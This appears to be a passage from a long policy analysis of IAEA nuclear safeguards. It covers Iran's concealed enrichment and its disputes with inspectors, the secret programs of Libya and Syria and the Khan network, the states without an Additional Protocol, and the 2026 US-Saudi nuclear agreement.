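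In March 2003 inspectors noticed that one of the cylinders from 1991 was lighter than declared, and Iran admitted that 1.9 kilograms of the gas was missing. It blamed leaking valves and summer temperatures of up to 55 degrees Celsius in the storage area. The IAEA did not find this explanation technically credible.

The August swipes from Kalaye contained both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, despite the renovation. In October Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges there between 1999 and 2002 and had enriched uranium to 1.2 percent. Early that month it told inspectors that it had scrapped the Kalaye centrifuges, but by the end of the month it had brought them out from another location in Tehran.

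The swipes got the most attention, but the missing gas and the experts' judgment also made it much harder for Iran to keep denying the tests.

### Tracing the particles

In February 2004, Iran's explanation for the dust still did not fit all the samples. The IAEA reported that month that parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched uranium, while imported parts carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. If the imported parts had contaminated everything else, the dust on the two groups should have been more similar. Inspectors also found uranium enriched to 36 percent almost entirely in one room at Kalaye, with only negligible traces on the imported parts.

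To resolve this, the IAEA needed samples from Pakistan, where the parts had originated before passing through the smuggling network of the engineer A. Q. Khan. Pakistan supplied centrifuge parts for sampling in 2005, and that September the IAEA reported that the results on balance supported Iran's account of most of the highly enriched particles. In early 2006 the agency was still investigating the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones (IAEA 2006).

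So most of the highly enriched uranium probably did not come from secret enrichment in Iran. Establishing even this took more than two years and another government's help. But the particles were still useful, because they had led Iran to admit that it had foreign suppliers.

### Other admissions in 2003

Iran had also used its material accounts to hide uranium. In 1998 it reported that some uranium had been lost during processing, but it had used part of that uranium in secret experiments, including the separation of a tiny amount of plutonium. In July 2003 an analysis of waste revealed a depleted uranium compound that Iran had said it never produced. Iran admitted making it the following month.

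Public reports led the IAEA to several more sites. Two were near Hashtgerd, west of Tehran, and one of these was mainly an agricultural research site. The other, Lashkar Ab'ad, was a laser laboratory where inspectors saw no enrichment work in August 2003. Two months later, Iran admitted that it had built a pilot plant for laser enrichment there and had used it from October 2002 until early 2003, after Natanz had been exposed. Iran had dismantled the equipment in May 2003, the same month the IAEA asked about the two sites. Inspectors also visited three locations at the Kolahdouz industrial complex in Tehran and saw no enrichment work.

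In its third report, in November 2003, the IAEA concluded that Iran had concealed an 18-year centrifuge program and a 12-year laser program. It had found no evidence so far that the undeclared work was for weapons, but said it would take time to be sure because of Iran's past concealment.

### The first years under the protocol

Iran signed the Additional Protocol on December 18, 2003, and began to apply it before ratification. The following month, inspectors took swipe samples at the workshops that made Iran's centrifuge parts. Iran had supplied the names and addresses of these workshops, most of which belonged to military industrial organizations. The visits also revealed two subsidiaries of Kalaye Electric, one of which could test and assemble centrifuges.

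This was a great improvement on Kalaye, where inspectors had waited about six months to take swipe samples. The protocol was only part of the reason. In September 2003 the Board had given Iran until the end of October to answer its questions, and Iran had promised full disclosure before it signed the protocol. Inspectors had also visited Kolahdouz that autumn without the protocol.

The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran then stopped applying the protocol. Inspectors could still check the enrichment plants at Natanz and count the centrifuges installed there, but they no longer had the right to visit the centrifuge workshops. Without a count of all the centrifuges Iran made, they could not tell whether some were going to another plant.

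### Fordow and the reporting rule

On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that the plant was inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Their intelligence services had been watching the site, known as Fordow, for years. American officials believed that Iran had reported the plant because it had learned that they knew about it.

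Inspectors first visited the plant in October 2009. It was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges and was at an advanced stage of construction, but none had been installed. No uranium had arrived either, so swipe samples, which pick up traces of nuclear material, were no help. Iran said it wanted a backup in case an enemy bombed Natanz. Western governments replied that the plant was too small to fuel power reactors but large enough to make material for a weapon.

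Iran's legal defense was that it had reported Fordow early. In March 2007 it had announced a return to the 180-day rule, because its parliament had never ratified the change Iran had accepted in 2003. Under the 180-day rule, it did not yet have to report the plant. The IAEA answered that the rule Iran accepted in 2003 was part of an arrangement between the two sides, and that neither could modify or suspend it alone.

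Iran said it chose the site for Fordow in the second half of 2007, after it had gone back to the old rule. But satellite images showed that construction had resumed there in 2006, and other governments told the IAEA that design work on the plant had begun that year. If they were right, Iran broke the newer rule while still accepting it.

The IAEA's argument seems stronger. If a state could withdraw from the early-reporting rule whenever it wanted to build something, the rule would be almost useless. Iran's interpretation also brings back the problem that the Board tried to fix in 1992.

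It is harder to say whether the Additional Protocol would have exposed Fordow sooner. Iran could have left the plant out of its ten-year plans. Foreign governments knew about the site from intelligence for years before telling inspectors. As with Tarmiya in Iraq, the protocol would have helped most if those governments had shared what they knew earlier.

### The archive and the undeclared sites

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large archive on Iran's past weapons work. Israel published some of the documents in April and gave the IAEA access to the material. In September Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said another site in Tehran, in the Turquzabad district, was a secret nuclear warehouse.

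Iran was applying the protocol again, so the IAEA could ask for access. It took samples at Turquzabad in the spring of 2019. They contained particles of natural uranium that had been processed but not enriched, according to SpaceWar. In 2019 the IAEA also asked Iran about three other undeclared places. Iran refused access to two of them, Varamin and Marivan, for several months in 2020, but allowed it after the Board called on Iran to cooperate. Inspectors found processed uranium at both. They could learn little at the third, Lavisan-Shian, because it had undergone what the IAEA calls extensive sanitization.

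Inspectors reached Turquzabad too late to find what Iran had stored there. According to The Jerusalem Post, the IAEA later judged that Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment at the site from 2009 to 2018, but the agency does not know where these items went.

In February 2021, Iran again stopped applying the protocol, when inspectors had collected their samples but did not yet have an explanation for them. The IAEA could still ask questions under the ordinary safeguards agreement, but it had lost the right of complementary access that its inspectors had used to enter the three sites. In 2023, the IAEA said it had no further questions about the particles at Marivan, after Iran gave a possible explanation. It did not accept Iran's explanations for the other locations.

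The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), written at the Board's request, reviews all the evidence. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quotes the IAEA's conclusion that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and possibly other places, belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s. Some of the work used undeclared nuclear material. Albright notes that the IAEA also linked the sites to uranium missing from the Tehran laboratory where Iran had used much of the material it imported from China in 1991.

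### Iran's objections to the evidence

Iran called the archive a fabrication and said it did not have to answer allegations from hostile intelligence services. It had been making similar complaints since 2005, when the United States gave the IAEA documents about alleged warhead studies. Some governments that supplied evidence would not let the IAEA give Iran copies, which made it hard for Iran to examine documents it said were forged.

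That part of the complaint is reasonable. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it strongly opposed Iran's nuclear program. The forged Niger documents had also shown that governments can give inspectors false evidence. But inspectors collected the particles themselves, so Israel's motives could not have affected the swipe results unless it had planted the uranium.

In a 2025 reply circulated by the IAEA, Iran said its security services had found further clues that sabotage or another malicious act had contaminated the sites. Sabotage is hard to rule out from dust alone, but it would not explain why Lavisan-Shian needed such thorough cleaning or where the items stored at Turquzabad went.

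Iran's objection matters more to the question of what the uranium was for. Natural uranium particles show that somebody brought processed uranium to a place, but not that the work there was part of a weapons program. To conclude that, the IAEA needs other evidence, such as documents, buildings and purchases, and Iran can reasonably ask how the agency checked the documents.

### The enrichment plant at Isfahan

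On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time. The resolution faulted Iran for failing to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad (Iran International, *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*). The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. IAEA inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined the campaign.

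The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Those do not include the Isfahan plant, which inspectors have never seen. Diplomats think it is in a tunnel network that the campaign also targeted, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2026 the IAEA told its member states that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, and that Iran had not provided its design.

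Iran has therefore declared a plant without giving inspectors the information they need to check it. If Iran had reported the plant when it decided to build it, the IAEA would probably have known the location and design before the bombing. Under Iran's interpretation, it may not yet have had to report anything to the IAEA, as long as no nuclear material was about to arrive.

### Losing track of declared uranium

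Inspectors have also lost track of material they used to check routinely. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent before the bombing. The stock contains roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to check such material every month, and in July 2025 it warned Iran that a check was already overdue (IAEA, 2026). Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that he believed much of the stock was in the Isfahan tunnels, but inspectors have not been able to confirm this.

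Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how inspections might resume, but Iran declared the agreement terminated on November 20. In January 2026 the IAEA warned that without reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material (IAEA 2026). The following month, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the attacks hit nuclear facilities, among other places (*UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*), but Reuters reported in November that there had been no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025.

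Iran says that these attacks, and American threats of more, make normal inspections impossible. It also argues that the United States, as a Board member, would learn what inspectors found and could use it to choose targets. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that Iran also cited an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. At the November 2026 Board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning.

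Iran's fear that inspections could help an attacker is understandable, particularly when they would reveal where its enriched uranium is. But keeping that location secret would also help Iran if it wanted to move the uranium to a hidden enrichment plant, and inspectors cannot tell from outside which motive it has. The IAEA has proposed that inspectors return gradually. They could start at sites whose locations are already public, where a visit would give an attacker less new information.

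In the quarter before that meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. In early December 2026, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorized talks, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). He also said that Iran had the expertise to rebuild its damaged nuclear installations.

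## The hidden programs of Libya and Syria

Libya and Syria both had comprehensive safeguards agreements, but ran secret nuclear programs that foreign intelligence services found and routine inspections missed. Libya gave up its program in 2003 and showed it to inspectors within weeks. Syria denied everything after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, and inspectors did not see the uranium meant for that reactor until August 2026.

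### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and ran the country's enrichment plant, buying parts from companies across Europe. From the 1980s he used the same contacts to sell the technology, and Iran and North Korea became customers. In October 1990 an intermediary offered Khan's help to Iraq. Inspectors later found a record of the offer among the papers from Hussein Kamel's farm, and Iraq said it had suspected a trap.

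Libya placed the network's largest known order, for a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges. A Malaysian factory machined aluminum parts, Turkish workshops supplied motors and electronics, and a South African company built the piping that carries uranium gas to and from the machines. Khan's partner B. S. A. Tahir coordinated much of this work from Dubai.

A government that looked closely at its own exporters would have seen only one piece of the plant. The Malaysian company said it thought its parts were for the oil and gas industry. The Additional Protocol's export reports would not have helped, because Malaysia had no protocol and its government apparently did not know what the factory was making.

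### The seizure and the renunciation

American and British intelligence services had been inside the network for several years by 2003, as CIA Director George Tenet said publicly in February 2004. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who worked at the Malaysian factory, later said he had told the Americans about a shipment to Libya.

In early October 2003, the German-owned ship BBC China was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. Its owner diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto at the request of the United States and Britain, and officials there removed five containers. Even with informants in the network, they missed another container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. Libya reported it to the IAEA.

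Libya had approached Britain that spring, around the start of the Iraq invasion, to discuss giving up its unconventional weapons. American and British experts first visited Libyan weapons sites later in October, after the seizure. On December 19, 2003, Libya announced that it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

The Bush administration credited the Iraq war and the seizure for Libya's decision to give up its program. Other observers point out that Libya had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s and had already held secret talks with the United States. Both explanations are plausible and compatible. Sanctions gave Libya a reason to negotiate, and the captured parts made it very hard to leave enrichment out of the negotiations.

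The IAEA was not part of these talks. The United States and Britain had good reason to keep quiet while they were still tracing the network, because a question from inspectors in Tripoli could have exposed their informants. But during the delay, Khan's suppliers kept making and shipping parts.

### What inspectors found in Libya

Libya's safeguards agreement took effect in 1980, and over the next 23 years inspectors checked the country's declared material, mainly at a Soviet-supplied research reactor at Tajoura, near Tripoli. The IAEA reported to its Board in February 2004 that Libya had been importing nuclear material and doing undeclared work since the early 1980s.

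Some of this work took place at Tajoura itself. Between 1984 and 1990, scientists irradiated several dozen small uranium targets in the reactor and separated tiny amounts of plutonium from at least two of them. As in Iraq, the state secretly used a reactor that inspectors were visiting.

Libya had bought a small uranium conversion plant in portable modules and moved it between sites around Tripoli. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges from the Khan network and parts for about 200 more. It tested one successfully in October 2000 and later completed a group of nine. In 2002 it packed up the centrifuge equipment and moved it to another site for security. Libya had also received a large cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, but said it had never put any into the centrifuges.

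The network had even sold Libya documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon, but Libya had no working enrichment plant. Many parts for the 10,000 centrifuges had arrived, though not the rotors, which are among the hardest to make. ElBaradei thought Libya was still years from a bomb.

Inspectors could probably have found the plutonium work with swipe samples from Tajoura's laboratories. They had much less chance of finding the centrifuges, because Libya could move them by truck and, if its account is right, they carried no uranium dust.

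Libya agreed in late December 2003 to act as if an Additional Protocol were already in force and signed one in March 2004. That same month the IAEA Board found Libya in non-compliance but praised its cooperation and reported the case to the Security Council for information only. By September 2008 the IAEA had no remaining questions that needed special attention. Pakistan pardoned Khan after he confessed on television and never let the IAEA question him directly.

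### The building at Deir ez-Zor

Syria's secret reactor was at al-Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) traces how Israel discovered it. Amos Yadlin, then head of Israeli military intelligence, told the broadcaster Al Sharq that in 2006 Israel knew perhaps "5 or 6 out of 100" about Syria's nuclear work. In March 2007, according to the journalist David Makovsky, Israeli agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, while he was at an IAEA Board meeting. They copied photographs of the reactor building's interior from his computer.

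The structure in the photographs resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which uses graphite and natural uranium fuel, so Syria would not have needed an enrichment plant to fuel it. NTI gives the Yongbyon reactor's power as 25 megawatts of heat. A reactor of that size, running for most of a year, makes about six kilograms of plutonium, a little less than a significant quantity.

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked the United States to destroy the building. President George W. Bush preferred to expose it and apply diplomatic pressure. Israel bombed it on the night of September 5–6, 2007, and said nothing officially about the strike for more than ten years. Syria complained that Israel had violated its airspace but said little about the target. Syria demolished what was left, cleared the site and put up a new building.

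The United States did not brief the IAEA until April 2008, when it also made its evidence public. The next day ElBaradei complained that the agency had not received the information in time to check it, and he criticized Israel for bombing the site before inspectors could establish the facts.

Israel had an argument for acting alone. Its military intelligence believed the reactor would start operating in about two months, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material. Syria had no Additional Protocol, so inspectors might have had to request a special inspection, and North Korea had shown how long a government could resist one.

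American officials said they kept silent for seven months after the raid because they feared that publicity would push Syria into retaliating. That may have been a sound reason, but the silence gave Syria time to remove most of the evidence before inspectors could ask to see it.

### One visit and a stalemate

Inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008. Their swipe and soil samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria had declared no uranium there. It insisted that the building had been an ordinary military facility and that the particles came from Israeli munitions.

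The IAEA rejected the second claim because uranium munitions normally contain depleted uranium, and these particles were natural uranium. Othman disputed this in February 2009 and also denied that there had been any graphite at the site.

The IAEA asked to see three other locations that seemed to be connected with the building, and to examine the debris, but Syria refused. Satellite images showed landscaping work and the removal of large containers at the three locations shortly after the agency asked to visit them.

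ElBaradei and his successor, Yukiya Amano, never requested a special inspection, although the United States and others encouraged them to. Syria would probably have refused one, but a refusal would have forced a confrontation while the evidence was fresher. By not asking, the IAEA further weakened a power it had used only twice.

Instead, the agency compared the photographs and satellite images with its own observations, including the size of the building and its supply of cooling water. In May 2011 Amano told the Board that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. In June the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action.

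The case made little progress after that. In *IAEA BoG*, a statement for the United States, Hayden (2020) complained that the Director General was repeating the 2011 assessment "for the ninth straight year".

The first new evidence came in 2024, before rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad that December. Although his government still admitted nothing, it let inspectors take samples at three locations thought to be related to the reactor. Arms Control Association (2025) reports that samples from one location contained many particles of processed natural uranium, some consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step toward making fuel.

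### The uranium behind the walls

Syria's new government promised the IAEA unrestricted access in June 2025. On July 17, 2026, it wrote to the agency about a site Syria had never declared and invited inspectors to look for nuclear material there. Grossi and his team visited Syria the following month.

*Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) quotes Grossi as saying that inspectors had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material, and that they found boxes "scattered all over the place". *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (Axios, 2026) places the site outside Damascus. The team also saw a store holding large quantities of graphite, the material Othman had said was never at the reactor.

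Syrian workers were digging up the foundations at Deir ez-Zor in coordination with the IAEA, and by August 29 they had uncovered cooling infrastructure that the agency judged consistent with a reactor. Grossi later said the reactor had been "almost completed", and that the former government had very possibly set off explosions there to obstruct any investigation (Zappei and Colborne (2026), in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

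The IAEA reported its findings to member states on September 1. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) and Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, give these details:

| Location | What the IAEA reported |
|---|---|
| Deir ez-Zor | An undeclared reactor under construction |
| Newly declared store | About 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods |
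| First related location | Uranium conversion or fuel fabrication, or both |
| Second related location | Temporary storage of construction material |
| Third related location | Temporary storage of construction material; planned reprocessing |

The rest of the uranium was scrap and waste. The whole stock is about seven of the IAEA's "significant quantities" for natural uranium. The Yongbyon reactor's core holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria seems to have had roughly enough rods for a first load of fuel.

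The find also strengthened the legal case against the old government. In 2011 the Board had relied mainly on an unreported building that nobody had been able to examine intact. The case now also included tonnes of fuel-grade uranium, which Syria had been obliged to report under any reading of its agreement.

### Why the store stayed hidden

Nearly 19 years passed between the bombing and Syria's letter. Anyone who believed the building was a nearly finished reactor had reason to ask where its fuel was. The 2008 samples could show that some uranium had been at Deir ez-Zor, but not where Syria kept the rest.

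Uranium metal is also very compact. It weighs about 19 tonnes per cubic meter, so:

*volume = 73 ÷ 19 ≈ 3.8 cubic meters*

As a solid block, the entire stock of natural uranium would fit in a delivery van. Rods, scrap and boxes take up more room, but still far less than a reactor. Natural uranium is only weakly radioactive, and satellites cannot detect it through a wall. Syria could keep the fuel in an ordinary-looking building, even though it could not disguise the reactor well enough to fool Israel.

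Foreign governments may have known about the store well before the IAEA did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel had watched a facility called "Site 99" for two years and bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell. Israeli officials said the site held nuclear material from the reactor project. The United States and Israel spent more than a year discussing what to do about it. When the Americans raised it with the new Syrian government, officials there said they had not known about the material. The Americans brought in the IAEA only after Israel became suspicious of movements near the site.

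Axios strongly implies but does not state that Site 99 is the store Syria declared in July. However, an American official described the material as uranium concentrate, whereas inspectors found metal. Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, also gave a different account of how inspectors got in, saying that Syria had admitted them "on its own initiative", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nuclear material discovered in Syria, collected by IAEA, Damascus says*.

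If the two sites are the same, the IAEA's 2008 complaint applied again. The change of government was still essential, because Assad's officials were very unlikely to have helped inspectors break through the walls, and intelligence alone had not put the uranium under safeguards.

### The Board closes the case

On September 9, 2026, the Board decided by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia had submitted the resolution (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*). By then Syria had sent the IAEA design information for the reactor, fuel plant and store, as well as accounts for the uranium, and inspectors had installed cameras at the store. Syria says the uranium will stay in the country.

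The investigation continued. The IAEA had found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations it visited on August 19, but was still waiting for sample results (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). Farrey (2026) told the Board that Britain wanted to know where the uranium had come from (*Syria*). Albright's institute said the findings left gaps in what was known about reprocessing and North Korea's role.

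Grossi said he currently had no mandate to investigate the North Korean connection further. It is unclear who else will do so. Pescali (2026), in *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance*, points out that the United Nations no longer has a panel to track North Korea's involvement.

Closing the case was still defensible. The Board had to decide whether Syria was now meeting its own obligations, and the new government had corrected the violations that inspectors could establish. In its resolution, the Board also asked Grossi to report any further findings. But knowing who supplied the uranium and how much they supplied would help inspectors check whether 73 tonnes is all of it.

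The United States, Britain and the European Union urged Syria to bring an Additional Protocol into force. Syria had not signed one when the Board met, and no signature had been reported by early December. Without a protocol, Syria cannot receive the broader conclusion. Inspectors' access beyond its declared sites also depends largely on the current government's invitation, which a later government could withdraw.

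## States that have not accepted the Additional Protocol

Syria is among a shrinking minority of states that have not accepted the Additional Protocol. In June 2026, Japan's mission in Vienna told the IAEA's Board that 140 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, including newcomers Somalia and Guinea. The five recognized nuclear powers and India also have protocols, on different terms, bringing the total to 146 states.

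Australia brought the first Additional Protocol into force in December 1997, and most of the others followed between 2000 and 2010. Growth has since slowed. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 188 states without nuclear weapons, of which 137 had both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol at the end of 2024. That number rose by only three in the next year and a half, so about a quarter of these states still lack at least one of the two.

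Some governments sign an Additional Protocol and then take years to bring it into force. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, which lists each state's status at the end of 2024, shows that Armenia signed in 1997 but did not bring its protocol into force until 2004. The Board approved Algeria's text in 2004, but Algeria did not sign it until 2018 and had still not brought it into force by the end of 2024.

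Most of the states without a protocol have little nuclear activity. These are the main exceptions among members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty:

| State | Nuclear activity | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Power reactors, an enrichment plant and a submarine program | Not signed |
| Argentina | Power reactors and enrichment technology | Not signed |
| Egypt | Research reactors; first power station under construction | Not signed |
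| Algeria | Research reactors | Signed, not in force at the end of 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | A research reactor without fuel; plans for power reactors and enrichment | Not signed |
| Syria | Uranium and an unfinished reactor from the former government's secret program | Not signed |
| Iran | Highly enriched uranium and damaged enrichment plants | Signed in 2003, never ratified, not applied since 2021 |

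Israel and Pakistan have no protocol either, but they never joined the treaty and accept inspections only at particular plants.

### The holdouts' reasons

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and Brazil opposes making it the standard for IAEA safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2022 review conference, a draft final document called joining the protocol "the sovereign decision of any State" but encouraged every state to do so. The conference ended without adopting the draft.

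Supporters of the protocol reply that these states have already promised to declare all their nuclear material, so the protocol only helps the IAEA check an existing promise. That is true of the material, but the protocol also requires reports on workshops, research and exports that involve no nuclear material, so Brazil can fairly call it a new obligation. South Africa, which concluded a protocol in 2002, agrees that joining is voluntary but wants all states to join.

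Holdouts also complain that the nuclear powers accept fewer obligations under their own protocols. Russia's and China's, for instance, give inspectors no physical access. The usual answer is that there is little point in searching for a secret weapons program in a country that openly has one. That doesn't make the difference fair to a Brazilian company, which would have to open its workshops to inspectors when a Russian competitor would not.

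A related complaint is that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to work toward disarmament. Brazil's 2008 defense strategy ruled out further commitments under the treaty until those powers made progress on disarmament. This has achieved little as a bargaining position, since no nuclear power has disarmed to get Brazil to sign the protocol. It also deprives Brazil's neighbors, which have no nuclear weapons, of the assurance that the protocol would provide. Disarmament would require inspectors to look for hidden weapons and material, so states that want disarmament have reason to strengthen such inspections.

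Egypt has not accepted the Additional Protocol mainly because it does not want more inspections while Israel, a neighbor with nuclear weapons, stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Jordan, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates all have protocols in force, and Egypt's refusal has not brought Israel any closer to joining the treaty. Egypt may still see its signature as one of the few things it can offer in a regional deal.

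Brazil also has practical concerns. It wants to protect the design of its centrifuges, parts of which it has screened from inspectors' view. It is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine and does not want inspectors to learn military secrets. Comprehensive safeguards agreements let a state withdraw uranium from normal safeguards while it serves as naval fuel, and the Additional Protocol allows managed access for such cases. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan run enrichment plants under the protocol, and Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, has had one in force since 1997. These examples suggest that Brazil could protect its secrets under the protocol, though it would have to negotiate the details with the IAEA.

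Brazil and Argentina also point out that they already inspect each other. They were once nuclear rivals, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. A former rival has a strong motive to notice cheating. But ABACC mainly checks accounts of declared material, as the IAEA did before 1991. Its inspectors have no general right to visit undeclared places, so it cannot replace the protocol.

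### Pressure from suppliers

States that sell nuclear technology can make accepting the protocol a condition of sale. They coordinate their export rules mainly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member countries. The group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor.

In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules for enrichment and reprocessing technology. Suppliers should now sell it only to states that have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker* (2026) credits this change to a decade of diplomacy led by the United States. Until a buyer has an Additional Protocol, however, it may instead apply "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", including a regional accounting arrangement approved by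 the Board. Brazil and Argentina have such an arrangement in ABACC, so the rule puts little pressure on them to accept the protocol.

The rule is also nonbinding, and it does not cover ordinary power reactors, such as the four Russia is building in Egypt. Brazil can already enrich uranium without foreign technology. The rule is therefore most useful against a state that wants to enrich uranium but does not know how.

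American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel only to countries that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, called a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. Under a law passed for 2020, a president who wants a new agreement with a country that has not accepted the protocol must justify this to Congress. Few agreements have been made with such countries. The Arms Control Association (2026) lists those with Argentina and Brazil, concluded soon after the model protocol, and one with India, which later adopted a weaker protocol.

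### The US-Saudi agreement of July 2026

Supplier rules were meant to influence buyers like Saudi Arabia, which wants enrichment technology but has none. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". Talks with the United States lasted more than a decade, largely because Saudi Arabia would not accept the protocol or give up enrichment.

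The Trump administration dropped both demands. The two countries' energy ministers signed a 30-year agreement on July 20 and 22, 2026. Before Saudi Arabia can receive enrichment technology, the two governments must complete a two-year study and then agree in writing. Any plant that used American technology could enrich uranium to 5 percent, or to as much as 20 percent after a second study. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the first study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years.

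In place of the protocol, the two governments wrote a separate safeguards agreement for the IAEA to carry out. It borrows a good deal from the protocol. Saudi Arabia must describe each building used for the joint work, report related research, manufacturing and trade, and submit a ten-year plan. But the extra inspections apply only at "covered sites", where the joint work takes place:

| | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards text |
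|---|---|---|
| Area covered | The whole country | Sites used for US-Saudi cooperation |
| Notice of a visit | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already on the site | The same |
| Uranium mines and mills | Declared and open to inspectors | Apparently excluded if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Undeclared places | The IAEA can request access | Apparently no right of access |

If a visit to a covered site leaves a question unanswered, the United States and Saudi Arabia must consult the IAEA about how to resolve it, but neither country promises to let inspectors go anywhere else.

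Grossi has defended the arrangement. In September he called the protocol the "ideal setup" but said that for enrichment, conversion and reprocessing, inspectors would have powers "very, very similar" to those it grants, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). In November he called the result "very satisfactory" but acknowledged that the protocol gives more access. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* points out that Grossi was then running for United Nations secretary-general and needed the United States at least not to oppose him.

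Grossi is right about a declared enrichment plant, because inspectors could reach any part of it at two hours' notice and take environmental samples. But the protocol is most useful for looking beyond such plants. Under the Saudi terms, inspectors in Iraq would have had no new right to visit Tarmiya, even after a tip.

The gap already matters in Saudi Arabia. According to the Arms Control Association, the American government's assessment of the agreement mentions reports that Saudi Arabia worked with China on a plant to turn ore into uranium concentrate, and reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al Uyaynah. Saudi Arabia denied the first and declined to comment on the second. The Arms Control Association knows of no evidence that Saudi Arabia has violated the treaty, and a concentrate plant would not violate it. But under the protocol, Saudi Arabia would have to declare such a plant,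 and the IAEA could ask to take samples at the reported site. Without the protocol, inspectors would need an invitation or a special inspection.

Supporters also argue that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to Russia or China. An expert quoted by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that "US involvement ensures nonproliferation cooperation". The Arms Control Association doubts that Russia or China would supply enrichment technology. Both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and neither has supplied this technology to Saudi Arabia so far, despite working with the Saudis on other nuclear projects.

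The better argument for the deal is that the United States insisted on the protocol for years without success, and these terms at least give inspectors more than they have now. The deal's main drawback may be its effect on other countries. Iran has long objected to stricter rules than its neighbors accept, and it can now cite the Saudi terms. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its own agreement with the United States, but may ask to renegotiate if another state in the region gets better terms. Other suppliers may also decide that the 2011 rule no longer matters. The United States could argue that the new text counts as one of the "appropriate safeguards agreements" in the rule's exception, but that exception is for states that have yet to bring a protocol into force, and Saudi Arabia has not promised to bring one into force.

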